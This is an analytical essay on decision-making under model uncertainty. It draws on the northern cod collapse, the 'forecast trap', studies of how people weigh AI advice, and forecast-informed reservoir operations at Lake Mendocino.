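Northern cod catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), and the stock then declined. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters up to 200 miles from its coast and largely excluded foreign fleets. It aimed to catch about 18 percent of the harvestable fish each year. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod* gives the assessed weight of fish aged three and over as about 500,000 tonnes in the mid-1970s and 1.2 million by 1984. Quotas rose with the estimates, from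 155,000 tonnes in 1980 to 235,000 in 1989, as the management plan *Groundfish Newfoundland and Labrador Region NAFO Subarea 2 Divisions 3KLMNO* (2022) records.

Government scientists estimated the fish stock by working backwards from the catches and comparing the results with two measures of abundance, an autumn survey by research vessels and the catch rate of commercial trawlers. By 1986, the trawlers' catch rates suggested that the stock had grown since 1983, while the surveys suggested that it had declined. The assessment assumed that the truth lay somewhere in between.

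Inshore fishers had been catching less. Barbara Neis, a sociologist who interviewed many of them about their careers, described the change in testimony to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans (*Evidence*, 2005). A fisher who had once set a few large-mesh nets 20 miles from shore might soon be working 80 or 90 miles out because "there was nothing left in between". Many also used more nets and smaller mesh. This extra effort propped up their landings and partly hid the decline. Officials tended to blame poor inshore catches on cold water or on fishers switching to other species. They had no inshore data to test either explanation because the research surveys covered only offshore waters.

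Some scientists reached the same conclusion as the fishers. In *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*, Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich describe a 1986 internal paper by George Winters, who headed another division of the fisheries department in Newfoundland. Winters argued that the assessments had overestimated the stock since 1977 because they relied too heavily on trawler catch rates. He also found that inshore catches tended to be lower when trawlers took a larger share of the stock offshore, which suggested that the cause was overfishing rather than cold water. That year, Memorial University researchers led by Derek Keats reached similar conclusions in a review paid for by inshore fishers. The department dismissed it as superficial and biased.

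Yet the department's own advisory committee agreed with much of this in November 1986. It accepted that past assessments had overestimated the stock, and that meeting the target would have required catches 30 to 70 percent lower than those it had advised. It then described the uncertainty as "not unusual" for cod and repeated the earlier estimates of growth.

That autumn's survey found far more cod than the previous ones. Hutchings and colleagues point out that the stock could not have grown so much in one year. But the result agreed with the trawlers' catch rates, and scientists included it in the 1987 assessment. They may have been less suspicious of it because it removed an awkward conflict between the surveys and the catch rates.

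By late 1988, better methods and two more years of data had changed the assessment. Harris reported that the fishing mortality rate had been at least double the target since 1977. It was now at least 0.45, which corresponds to about 36 percent of the harvestable fish a year. He urged an immediate cut to 0.30 (about 26 percent) and then to the target of 0.20 (about 18 percent). He also wrote that the open scepticism of inshore fishers might have warned officials if they had been less committed to the belief that their strategy was working.

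For 1991, the scientific committee identified options of 100,000, 150,000 and 170,000 tonnes. Only the lowest met the target, but the committee advised that there was no need to return to the target that year. A second committee of government and industry representatives dropped the lowest option and added the existing level of 200,000 tonnes. It had little information about how likely the stock was to grow or shrink under each option. The minister chose 190,000 tonnes.

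In July 1992 the government closed the commercial fishery, expecting to reopen it after two years. It projected that the weight of spawning fish would grow more than sixfold by 1994, at 126 to 200 percent a year. Published estimates for this stock implied growth of 9 to 19 percent a year, at which a sixfold increase would take 10 to 21 years. The government lifted the moratorium in 2024, although it had allowed limited inshore fishing in most years before then.

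### Why trawler catch rates misled, and how much it mattered

Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, explain that total catch divided by total effort measures stock size best when differences in vessel, gear, area and season have little effect. Cod trawlers did not meet these conditions, because they went wherever the fish were and their equipment kept improving.

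Suppose a stock consists of 100 shoals of 10,000 tonnes each, and trawlers fish only inside shoals. If 60 shoals disappear, 60 percent of the fish are gone, but an hour's trawling in one of the remaining 40 shoals still catches as much as before. An inshore fisher who waits for the cod to migrate to the coast would notice the loss much sooner.

Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) concluded in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* that the cod also moved south in the early 1990s, rather than only appearing to because trawlers had fished out local groups in turn. A catch rate from one area could therefore change because fish had died or because they had swum elsewhere.

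In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, the fisheries scientist Peter Shelton tested the role of catch rates by re-estimating the stock from research surveys alone. He found that catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but found no evidence that the assumed link between catch rates and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. Many accounts, however, treat the misuse of catch rates as the main lesson of the collapse.

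His result suggests that removing catch rates would not have been enough, though it doesn't show that they are a good measure. This fits the history, since the misleading result of 1986 came from a research survey. Replacing one flawed data source with another would still have left officials with a single estimate and no plan for what to do if it was wrong.

### Model error and political choice

Model error explains much of the overfishing until the late 1980s. Officials thought the catch was 18 percent of the fish, but it was about twice that share. The department made the error harder to find by withholding survey data from its scientists outside the assessment team and publishing a consensus that left out dissenting views.

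Officials knew about the overfishing by the time the minister set the 1991 quota. The quota exceeded the target level by 90,000 tonnes, of which 70,000 fell within the scientific committee's range of options and 20,000 went beyond it. The minister was responsible for the choice, but the scientists had told him that a return to the target could wait. *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), by the advocacy group Probe International, blames politicians for subsidising the fleet and setting catches above the recommended levels. Its criticism of the subsidies is fair, but it places too little blame on the assessments.

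Political choice is easier to isolate in another case that Hutchings and colleagues describe, because no model error explains the outcome. In the 1980s, government scientists thought that salmon in British Columbia's Nechako River needed a flow of around 124 cubic metres per second or more. The minister asked for a "more reasonable" position, and the department lowered its claim against an aluminium company to about 63. In 1987 it settled for 26.5.

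In hindsight, a rough calculation shows how much the cod decision depended on the relative size of the two losses. Setting the 1991 quota at the target level would have reduced that year's catch by 90,000 tonnes. The moratorium lasted 32 years. Assuming a lost catch of 100,000 tonnes a year, and ignoring discounting and the small inshore catches, the total loss was 3.2 million tonnes, or about 36 times as much. The cut would have been worth making if it had even a 3 percent chance of preventing the closure. If preventing the closure had taken ten years of such cuts, they would have needed about a 28 percent chance of success.

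Nobody knows whether a cut in 1991 would have had that chance. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's current model estimates that natural mortality peaked at 2.5 around 1992 to 1994, a rate at which causes other than fishing kill more than 90 percent of the older fish each year. The Independent's *How Many Fish Are in the Sea?* reports that George Rose and Carl Walters applied a different model to the same data and found that overfishing played a much larger role. If the department is right, a lower quota would have saved fewer fish, but a larger stock at the start of the bad years would probably still have helped.

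### The cod quota in 2026

SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* lists the reopened fishery's quotas as 18,000 tonnes in 2024, 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026. The latest assessment estimates 542,000 tonnes of spawning fish (95 percent interval 423,000 to 696,000) and a 70 percent probability that the stock is in the "healthy zone".

Part of this improvement comes from changes in the benchmarks. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) had not yet defined a lower boundary for the healthy zone. The limit below which the department considers the stock critically depleted has also fallen, from 800,000 tonnes in 2022 to about 240,000 now. By the old limit, today's stock would still be critically depleted. *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026), by the conservation group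 Oceana Canada, attributes the new label largely to such changes and denies that the amount of cod has meaningfully increased. The department concedes that the stock's status has improved more than its biomass alone supports. But its model shows that spawning biomass has nearly doubled since 2022, so the group's denial goes too far unless the model is wrong.

There are reasons to doubt the model. Scientists tag cod, and fishers have returned fewer tags than expected given the larger catches. This could mean that boats are catching a small share of a large stock, or that fewer people report tags. Because of the conflict between tag returns and catches, the model's past estimates changed whenever new data arrived, so the scientists temporarily left out all tagging data since 2020. In 1986 their predecessors settled a similar conflict by choosing a point in the middle. The current assessment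 instead describes the problem and gives probabilities for each level of catch.

| Yearly catch (tonnes) | Chance of a smaller spawning stock in 2029 | Chance of being critically depleted in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 1% |
| 42,867 (authorised for 2025–26) | 36% | 3% |
| 64,301 | 44% | 5% |
| 85,734 | 53% | 8% |

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) gives a total harvest rate of 12 percent. If that rate refers to spawning biomass, the total harvest would be about 65,000 tonnes. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) puts total catches above 65,000 tonnes. The third row of the table is therefore closest to the new quota.

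Compared with the second row, it allows about 64,000 tonnes more catch over three years and raises the risk of critical depletion by about 2 percentage points. The increase would be worthwhile unless the loss from critical depletion exceeded 50 times the extra catch, or about 3.2 million tonnes, which is over 50 years of fishing at the new quota. This calculation is crude because rounding could put the extra risk anywhere between 1 and 3 points, the projections stop in 2029, and the fleet could catch some of the extra fish later anyway. But if the model's figures are roughly right, the increase is the better choice, and opponents have to argue that the model understates the risk. That argument is reasonable, given how far off the assessments of the 1980s were.

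A lower quota would also hurt coastal communities. The government has reserved 70 percent of the new quota for the inshore fleet, and the harvesters' union, FFAW-Unifor, welcomed the assessment in *Northern Cod Assessment Shows Stock in Healthy Zone* (2026). Inshore fishers thought the assessments in the 1980s were too optimistic, so their union's support is some evidence for this one, although its members also gain from a larger catch.

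### The forecast trap

Carl Boettiger's simulation study *The Forecast Trap* also explains why the model with the best forecasts can lead to a worse quota. When fish have a fixed price and catching them costs nothing extra, the best policy is roughly to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch the surplus. A model therefore gives good advice if it gets that size right, even if the rest of its forecast is badly wrong.

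The 2021 manuscript of *The Forecast Trap* compares two simple models with a third that represents the truth. The table shows how much each stock would grow in a year, calculated from the manuscript's equations without random variation.

| Stock left after fishing | Growth according to Model 1 | Growth according to Model 2 | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.88 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
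| 10 | 7.50 | 0 | 0 |

Model 2's forecasts are much closer to the truth at every stock size in the table. But Model 2 predicts that the stock grows fastest at a size of 5, when it actually grows fastest at 8, as Model 1 predicts. A manager who trusts Model 2 keeps the stock near 5 and catches about 0.63 a year. A manager who trusts Model 1 keeps it near 8 and catches 1.64, which is far less than the 8.00 Model 1 predicted but more than twice the other manager's catch.

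The manager who uses Model 2 gets little warning. The model predicts that a stock of 5 will grow to 6.25, but it reaches about 5.63, which is within the random variation that the model allows. On these figures, the stock would fall short of the prediction in most years, so someone who recorded the direction of each error might become suspicious. Without such a record, the manager is likely to conclude that the fishery is naturally unproductive, when it produces so little because of heavy fishing.

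Learning from new data can make this worse. In one simulation, the manager began 99 percent sure of Model 1, but a single year of observations made Model 2 look almost certain. The manager then earned 58 percent less than they would have by sticking with Model 1. With 42 candidate models, the loss was 32 percent.

The trap is possible, but not inevitable, when a model with the wrong biology can still imply the best policy and the true process is not among the models compared. The second condition practically always holds in a real fishery, because no model captures everything that happens in the sea.

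A more complex simulation, with striped bass, herring and fish-eating cormorants, gave a similar result. The model with accurate forecasts led to 38 percent of the best achievable outcome, while a less accurate one came close to the best. Boettiger acknowledges that these constructed examples can't show how common the trap is in practice. But they do show that p in the follow threshold must be the probability that the recommended action is right. A manager who uses the system's forecast accuracy instead may set p much too high.

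One option is to try a quota lower than any of the models recommends. If the stock in the example grew to 8, Model 2 would predict growth of 0.80, but the manager would see about twice that. Another option is to choose a policy that does acceptably well under many models. Boettiger also mentions machine-learning systems that learn which action to take without forecasting anything. With these, nobody has to choose a model by its forecasts, but a manager who disagrees has even less to check, because there is no forecast to compare with what happened.

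Northern cod shows how hard it would be to recognise the trap. The department's benchmarks have fallen partly because its estimates of natural deaths and fish growth have changed. If heavy fishing had caused those changes, lower benchmarks would help to keep the stock small. That seems unlikely for recent years, because the model estimates that fishing mortality has been below 0.05 since 2004. A shortage of capelin, the cod's main prey, is a more plausible cause. However, the mortality estimate comes from the same model that sets the benchmarks.

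## Choosing an action between obeying and refusing

Besides following or overriding the advice, the manager in the invented reservoir case can ask a second expert, combine two forecasts, release half the water, or wait for another measurement. Most of these options work better if the manager has already taken one step that can't be taken afterwards.

### Writing down a judgment first

Before looking at the machine's advice, the manager should write down what they would do. The note takes a few minutes. It should give the intended release, a forecast of the inflow with a likely range, the chance of a flood as a percentage, and the main reason. The software or a colleague keeps the machine's output hidden until the note is finished.

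People who have already seen the advice cannot reliably say what they would have thought without it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten sets of past decisions, four of which had no record of what the advised participants thought beforehand. For those four, the researchers estimated how many participants had changed their minds by comparing them with a separate group that worked without advice, but a dam manager has no such group.

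The note also keeps the manager's forecast separate from the machine's. If the manager's forecast has already shifted towards the machine's, agreement between the two is weak evidence that they are right, and averaging them partly counts the machine's forecast twice.

Writing a judgment down is useful mainly for what the manager can do with the note afterward. The experiments Miller cites suggest that writing it down may not improve the decision by itself.

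### The independent tie-break

Berger and colleagues compared the independent tie-break, in which a second expert settles disagreements without seeing the machine's advice, with ordinary advice-taking, in which one person sees the machine's recommendation and makes the final choice. In their data, 1,229 people made 41,809 decisions between two options about 3,220 cases. Four of the ten datasets come from medicine, two on skin cancer and two on growths found during colonoscopies. The other six cover beer reviews, book reviews, fake hotel reviews, news headlines, deepfake videos and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested, so none of the ten concerns natural resources.

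The tie-break was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95 percent interval 3.73 to 5.27). The difference came from the roughly one third of cases where the first person and the machine disagreed.

| When the person and the machine disagreed | Advised person | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the machine's answer when it was right | 34% | 71% |
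| Rejected the machine's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

The 80 percent may not reflect good judgment, because advised people also rejected the machine in 66 percent of the cases where it was right. They mostly kept their first answer. With only two options, someone who disagrees with a wrong machine is already right and only has to keep their answer. A tie-breaker can't do this, because they have no first answer to keep.

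Tie-breakers were hardly better than advised people at telling good advice from bad. They sided with the machine 71 percent of the time when it was right and 53 percent when it was wrong, a gap of 18 points, compared with 14 for advised people. But they sided with it much more often than advised people did, by 37 points when it was right and 33 when it was wrong. The machine disagreed and was right in 21 percent of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13 percent. Tie-breakers therefore gained about 7.8 points (0.21 × 37) and lost about 4.3 (0.13 × 33). The net gain of 3.5 points, calculated from rounded averages, is close to the pooled estimate.

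By the same arithmetic, always following the machine would have been right in 21 of every 34 disagreements, the same number as the tie-breakers. The tie-break was therefore about as accurate on average, but it meant that a person had approved every decision.

When the machine was wrong, tie-breakers did slightly worse than a coin flip because the same cases tend to mislead both people and machines. A mole that the software wrongly classifies as harmless may well look harmless to a second dermatologist too.

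### Who should break the tie, and what it costs

If everyone's mistakes were independent, the accuracy of the tie-break would be

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a,

where *a* is the machine's accuracy and *h* that of each expert. The first term covers cases where the machine and the first expert are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second expert settles correctly. It follows that the tie-break beats the machine alone only if

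(h / (1 − h))² > a / (1 − a).

In the invented reservoir example, the experts are right 75 percent of the time and the machine 85 percent. The left side is 9 and the right side about 5.7, so the tie-break should help. For the fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time and the machine 87 percent. The left side is about 1.1 and the right side 6.7, so a tie-break would lose much of the machine's accuracy. Advice with explanations clearly beat the tie-break in only three of 16 comparisons, all of them on this dataset.

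Overlapping mistakes make it harder for a second expert to do better than following the machine. In the invented record, the machine was right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so the second expert would have to be right in more than 30 of them.

The second expert's skill therefore matters a lot. In the five studies that tested the same people with and without advice, the least accurate third gained 17 points more when a top performer broke the tie than when they saw the advice themselves. Top performers gained 5.6 points more when another top performer broke the tie. When the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, every group did slightly worse than when they saw the advice themselves.

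Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior staff for this role, since most cases never reach them. In the datasets, 22 to 49 percent of cases needed a second person, as would 40 of the 200 storms at the invented reservoir. The operator of a small dam could arrange for the manager of a neighbouring one to be on call, which would take perhaps an hour's work each time.

The arrangement may work less well in practice than in the study, because nobody in the study broke a tie. The researchers paired decisions that people had made alone and calculated what each pair and the machine would have concluded. A real tie-breaker knows from the phone call that there is a dispute, and may guess which side a familiar colleague is on. Also sending over some undisputed storms would make this harder to guess.

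### When the machine's errors are catastrophic

The study counts every mistake equally, but at the invented reservoir, wrongly holding the water costs 40 million and wrongly releasing it costs 10 million. The next table applies the study's average rates to a disagreement in which the machine advises holding and is 75 percent likely to be right.

| Who decides | Chance of being right | Expected loss |
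|---|---|---|
| Always follow the machine | 75% | 10 million |
| Tie-breaker | 65% | 7.5 million |
| Advised manager | 45.5% | 6.95 million |
| Always override it | 25% | 7.5 million |

The tie-breaker is right far more often than the advised manager but loses more money, because the tie-breaker's mistakes lead to more floods. With these rates, the tie-breaker is the better choice only if a flood does less than about 3.4 times the harm of a shortage. If a flood cost 100 million, the expected loss would be about 15 million with the tie-breaker and 10 million with the advised manager. Rates from skin lesions and hotel reviews may not hold for storms, but the problem would arise wherever a second expert tends to miss the same dangers as the machine.

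The remedy is to treat the second opinion as evidence, not as a deciding vote. If the second expert agrees with the machine, the chance that the machine is right rises from 75 to about 80 percent, which is the follow threshold, so holding and releasing are equally good. If the second expert agrees with the manager, that chance falls to 65 percent and the manager should release. The second opinion is therefore too weak to make holding the water the better choice. A second expert who was right 80 percent of the time, whichever side was correct, would be much more useful. If that expert agreed with the machine, the chance that the machine is right would rise to 92 percent, and following the expert's verdict in either case would cut the expected loss to 3.5 million.

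A tie-break also misses every error that the first expert and the machine share. At the invented reservoir, they were both wrong about 20 storms, twice as many as the machine got wrong when they disagreed, and nobody would have called the second expert for any of the 20. If missing a flood would be catastrophic, the second expert should also review the large storms on which the first expert and the machine agree.

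### Consulting several AI systems

A manager without a colleague to call could ask more machines. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this in *More Isn't Always Better* with 260 people, who each made 50 predictions about a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone wanted a second date. Participants recorded an answer and their confidence in it, then saw advice from one, three or five AI systems and answered again. Each system was right exactly 70 percent of the time.

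In two of the three tasks, three systems helped more than one did. In the income task, average accuracy was 73.7 percent with three systems and 70.6 percent with one. In the dating task, median accuracy was 68 percent with three and 64 percent with one. Five systems brought no further benefit in any task.

People often followed unanimous advice even when it was wrong. When all three systems opposed them, people who had the right answer kept it in only 21 to 42 percent of cases, depending on the task. If one of the three agreed with them, they kept it in 60 to 75 percent. But a single dissenting system also made people less willing to accept a correct majority. With five systems, people still improved on their first answers when the split was four to one, but not when it was three to two.

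The systems were all decision trees (chains of yes-or-no rules) built from the same 500 training cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. The same would be true of agreement among three products trained on the same river's records. Using extra software takes little time, but before paying for a second system, a manager should ask how often it has been right when the first was wrong.

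### Averaging forecasts

When the disagreement is about a number, the manager doesn't have to choose a side. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research in which people preferred to pick the opinion they thought best but rarely beat a simple average. If the forecasters differ in accuracy, *inverse-variance weighting* does better. Each forecast xᵢ gets a weight of one divided by the square of its typical error σᵢ:

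combined forecast = Σ(xᵢ / σᵢ²) / Σ(1 / σᵢ²).

In another invented example, the machine forecasts a peak storm inflow of 140 cubic metres per second, with a typical error of 20. The manager forecasts 200, with a typical error of 40. The weights are 1/400 and 1/1,600, or four to one, so the combined forecast is 152, with a typical error of about 18. If the reservoir would spill at any inflow above 180, and errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a spill is about 6 percent. It would be 69 percent based on the manager's forecast alone and 2 percent based on the machine's.

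The calculation takes a minute once staff have a record of both parties' past errors. It assumes that the forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent. Correlated errors lower the manager's weight, as described earlier, and limit the value of extra machines. An average of *n* equally accurate forecasts, with correlation *r* between the errors of each pair, is only as accurate as an average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts.

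Averaging two forecasts makes no sense when staff know that one is wrong, for instance because of a stuck gauge. A very large gap between the forecasts is a warning of such an error. If their typical errors are 20 and 40, they should usually differ by about 45, so a difference of 150 suggests a fault or a missing fact. In the 1986 cod assessment, taking the midpoint between two conflicting measures hid the fact that one was misleading.

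An average can also fall between two possible outcomes and match neither, as with the storm that would bring either 40 or 120 millimetres of rain. The manager then needs the probability of each outcome. The same applies to classifications, such as whether a stand of spruce has beetles. Felling half the stand could cut down healthy trees and still leave beetles behind.

### Taking a partial step

In the first invented storm, the manager could release half the water. This would cost 5 million if the machine is right that the storm will be weak, and 12 million if it is wrong. The table gives the expected loss, in millions, for the 75 percent record and for each of the two kinds of storm it includes.

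| Action | Machine right | Machine wrong | Expected loss, all storms (75%) | Ordinary storms (93%) | Extreme storms (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 40 | 10 | 2.9 | 26.7 |
| Release half | 5 | 12 | 6.75 | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| Release in full | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 |

On the overall record, releasing half is the best choice because the first half of the space prevents 28 of the 40 million in flood damage for half the cost in water. If it prevented only half the damage, the expected loss would be 8.75 million, midway between the losses for the other two choices. A compromise beats both extremes only when the damage falls faster than the cost rises.

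With these losses, the half release is best when the machine's chance of being right is between about 71 and 85 percent. Once the manager knows what kind of storm is coming, the better choice is to hold the water before an ordinary storm and release it in full before an extreme one. Some compromises therefore take the place of a check the manager could have made.

The option to release half also makes the second opinion more valuable. The manager releases half if the second expert agrees with the machine and everything otherwise. Even with the study's mediocre tie-breakers, this lowers the expected loss from 6.75 million to about 6.4 million, which saves far more than an hour of the colleague's time would cost.

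### Waiting for one more measurement

Suppose a new weather forecast will arrive in the morning and will correctly identify 80 percent of strong storms and 80 percent of weak ones. If the manager waits for it, there will still be time to release half the water. The expected loss is 5.15 million if the manager waits and releases half only if the forecast shows a strong storm, and 5.1 million if the manager releases half tonight and decides about the rest in the morning. Both plans are clearly better than making the whole decision tonight.

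Releasing half early is safer if something goes wrong. Waiting has no downside as long as the manager can still act on what they learn, but a gate could jam overnight. The expected loss would then be 6.75 million for a manager who had released half and 10 million for one who had waited.

How long that is depends on the outlets. Delaney, Hartman and colleagues, in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multi-Purpose Reservoir*, give the limits for Lake Mendocino in northern California. When the water is in the lower part of the space reserved for floods, operators may release at most 4,000 cubic feet per second, or about 7,900 acre-feet a day (an acre-foot is 1,233 cubic metres). They also have to change the flow gradually, because a sudden drop can strand young salmon on gravel bars. A release that seems reversible may therefore take hours to stop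 safely.

The manager must also decide what to measure. Tan, Sagan and colleagues studied which parts of a machine's assessment are most worth having a person check (*When Should Humans Step In?*, 2026). In their simplest model, the value of a check is β²σ², where σ² is the variation in the human assessment that the machine's output can't predict, and β is how strongly that variation affects the outcome.

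For example, a trip to measure snow might reveal depths that differ from the machine's estimate by 10 centimetres either way, with each centimetre adding 3 cubic metres per second to the inflow. The value of that trip is (10 × 3)², or 900. A visit to a gauge might reveal differences of 2 centimetres, each adding 5 cubic metres per second, for a value of 100, so the snow trip is better. Staff don't need to visit a gauge that always reads 50 centimetres too low, because they can add 50 to every reading.

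Tan and colleagues tested the idea on 3,408 submissions to a computer science conference, using language models to rate ten aspects of each paper. Human ratings of the three best-chosen aspects predicted reviewers' overall scores almost as well as human ratings of all ten. Checking the aspects where people and the machine disagreed most worked much worse. The result is probably optimistic, because another language model extracted the human ratings from finished reviews. But it still gives a reservoir manager a reason not to spend the last hour of daylight checking whichever reading looks strangest.

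### A rule agreed in advance at Lake Mendocino

Staff can also settle much of the disagreement before any storm arrives. Lake Mendocino stores water for towns and farms along the Russian River and protects them from floods, and the US Army Corps of Engineers controls its flood releases. The old rules required operators to keep a fixed amount of space empty in winter, whatever the forecast. CBS News' *Lake Mendocino reservoir at capacity; will use new water release guidelines* reports that in 2013, when heavy December rain gave way to a dry winter, the Corps kept releasing water until May, as its guidelines required, and much of the summer supply was gone.

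*Forecast-informed reservoir operations* let operators keep some of that water when no large storm is in sight. The version that Delaney and colleagues designed uses an *ensemble*, a set of 61 equally likely forecasts of the inflow over the next 15 days. Each day, a computer takes the following steps:

1. It calculates how full the lake would become under each of the 61 forecasts if operators released nothing.
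2. For each of the next 15 days, it counts the share of forecasts in which the lake exceeds a storage limit of 111,000 acre-feet. That share is the risk.
3. It compares the risk with a *risk tolerance curve*, which sets the highest acceptable risk for each day ahead.
4. If the risk is too high on any day, it schedules the smallest release that brings the risk back under the curve.

For example, suppose the curve allows a 10 percent risk of exceeding the limit five days ahead. At most six of the 61 forecasts may then exceed it, but 15 do, a risk of 25 percent. If the seventh-highest forecast reaches 114,000 acre-feet, 3,000 above the limit, operators have to release 3,000 acre-feet within those five days, which takes about nine hours at 4,000 cubic feet per second. They repeat the calculation the next day with new forecasts.

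*Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies* (Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified curve that allows no risk for the first few days and more with each day after that. Operators can wait on a distant threat because forecasts improve as a storm approaches and there is still time to release water. The curve limits this waiting in advance, so nobody has to negotiate the limit during an emergency.

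People still make the important judgments, but earlier. To choose the curve, Delaney and colleagues simulated the years 1985 to 2010 with more than a thousand candidate curves. They scored each on how much water it left in the lake on 10 May and how much flooding it allowed downstream. Any curve that let water over the emergency spillway scored zero, because operators strongly wanted to avoid spills. A manager who disagrees with the rule can challenge these choices before the winter instead of disputing a single forecast.

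### What the simulations and live trials found

Taylor and colleagues report that, in the simulations, the rule raised the median amount of water stored at the end of the flood season by 33 percent without increasing flood risk. Delaney and colleagues also tested the method for choosing a curve, using 16 of the years to choose one and the other ten to test it. In four of five trials, the lake never spilled in the test years. In the fifth, the 16 years left out the great flood of 1986. The resulting curve was riskier, and the lake spilled when that flood was simulated.

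The ensemble forecasts were also biased. In the wettest months, actual inflows fell too often near the top of the forecast range, especially in forecasts one to six days ahead, so the true risk was often higher than the calculated risk. The bias was smaller for the largest forecast inflows, which matter most for flood releases.

Taylor and colleagues applied a similar rule to 14 other Californian reservoirs, using forecasts from 2013 to 2023. Average storage rose by 8.1 percent of capacity, but most of the gain came from raising the storage limit during a fairly dry decade. The forecasts mainly helped operators raise the limit without releasing water at the maximum safe rate more often. When the researchers tested each year with a rule fitted to the other years, three reservoirs exceeded their maximum safe release, on 20 days in total. Tying the storage limit to the larger floods of earlier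 decades prevented all 20 days of excess releases and reduced stored water by only about 4 percent. Managers with short records should consider doing the same.

The Corps approved the first live trial at Lake Mendocino in January 2019 (Coleman, 2019, *The Corps approves major deviation for Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations effort*). The regional water agency, Sonoma Water, believes that water kept in February 2020 probably stopped the lake from running dry in October 2021. This is plausible, because an agency official told CBS News that the lake had fallen to about 12,500 acre-feet, and it would have been empty without that much of the water saved earlier. But the agency helped to develop the programme, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the old rules.

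The change became permanent in October 2025. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* calls it the first redefinition of the flood-control rules in the dam's 66 years. Sonoma Water reports that the change increased storage by 20 percent in its first year. But extra winter storage doesn't guarantee a full lake in autumn. The Mendocino Voice's *Army Corps closes both Lake Mendocino boat ramps as water drops* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the water was more than 7 feet lower than a year before, and the Corps had closed both boat ramps.

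### What discretion remains

The permanent rule appears to be simpler than the simulated one. RRFC's *Coyote Valley Dam Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update*, a notice from a local water district, summarises the Corps' 2025 draft assessment. The draft lets operators store up to 11,650 acre-feet in the space reserved for floods, based on a single five-day forecast instead of an ensemble with a risk tolerance curve. At 4,000 cubic feet per second, they could release all of it in about a day and a half, well within the forecast period. Because the rules differ, the simulated gains don't show exactly what the adopted rule will achieve.

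Operators keep full control under the draft. The rule allows but does not require them to store the extra water, so an operator who distrusts a dry forecast can keep the lake lower. Operators may not decide on their own to store more than the rule allows. This puts the tighter limit on the more dangerous kind of override, although keeping the lake low too often would bring back the shortages that the rule was meant to prevent.

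The Corps' national regulation is even more cautious. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026) quotes a sentence added in 2016, under which operators may use forecasts for planning but should base releases on observed conditions "to the extent practicable". That phrase leaves room for a local rule like Lake Mendocino's, but an operator without one has little guidance on how far a forecast can justify a release.

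Developing such a rule takes years. The one for Lake Mendocino required 26 years of reconstructed forecasts, a simulation model and several winters of trials. OpenEI's *Supporting adoption of advanced forecast informed reservoir operations tools*, a white paper from January 2026, notes that smaller operators often lack the data and support to use probabilistic forecasts at all. A small dam could start with a single written limit, such as releasing water whenever the forecast chance of a flood exceeds 20 percent. At the invented reservoir, this limit would make the 80 percent follow threshold a standing instruction.

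## How experts misjudge advice, and how a log of overrides shows it

A written limit for emergencies leaves the manager free to override the advice on most other days. People misuse this freedom by following advice too readily or by overriding it too readily. Managers cannot reliably tell from memory which mistake they make more often, because one flood after bad advice is easier to remember than twenty quiet nights after good advice.

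### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias* is the habit of following a machine despite available information that contradicts it. Much of the research on it took place in highly automated cockpits, where pilots tended to rely on automatic cues instead of looking for information themselves. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two resulting errors. A dam manager commits an *omission error* by missing a rising river because the system raised no alarm, and a *commission error* by opening the gates on the machine's advice while the river is plainly low.

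*Algorithm aversion* is the habit of rejecting a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the alternative. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people predicted business students' performance from their admissions data. Participants often preferred human forecasts despite clear evidence that the algorithm's were better. Later experiments found that people would accept somewhat less accuracy in return for some control over the algorithm's output.

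The idea of algorithm aversion became so popular that business articles advised managers on how to overcome it. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argued in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. The type of task may partly explain the disagreement. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, where someone could in principle find out the truth now, while most studies of aversion involve forecasts, where everyone is sometimes wrong. If the type of task does matter, a forester with a beetle map is more likely to follow it too readily, and a dam manager with an inflow forecast is more likely to override it too readily. But the pattern may only reflect which tasks researchers chose to study.

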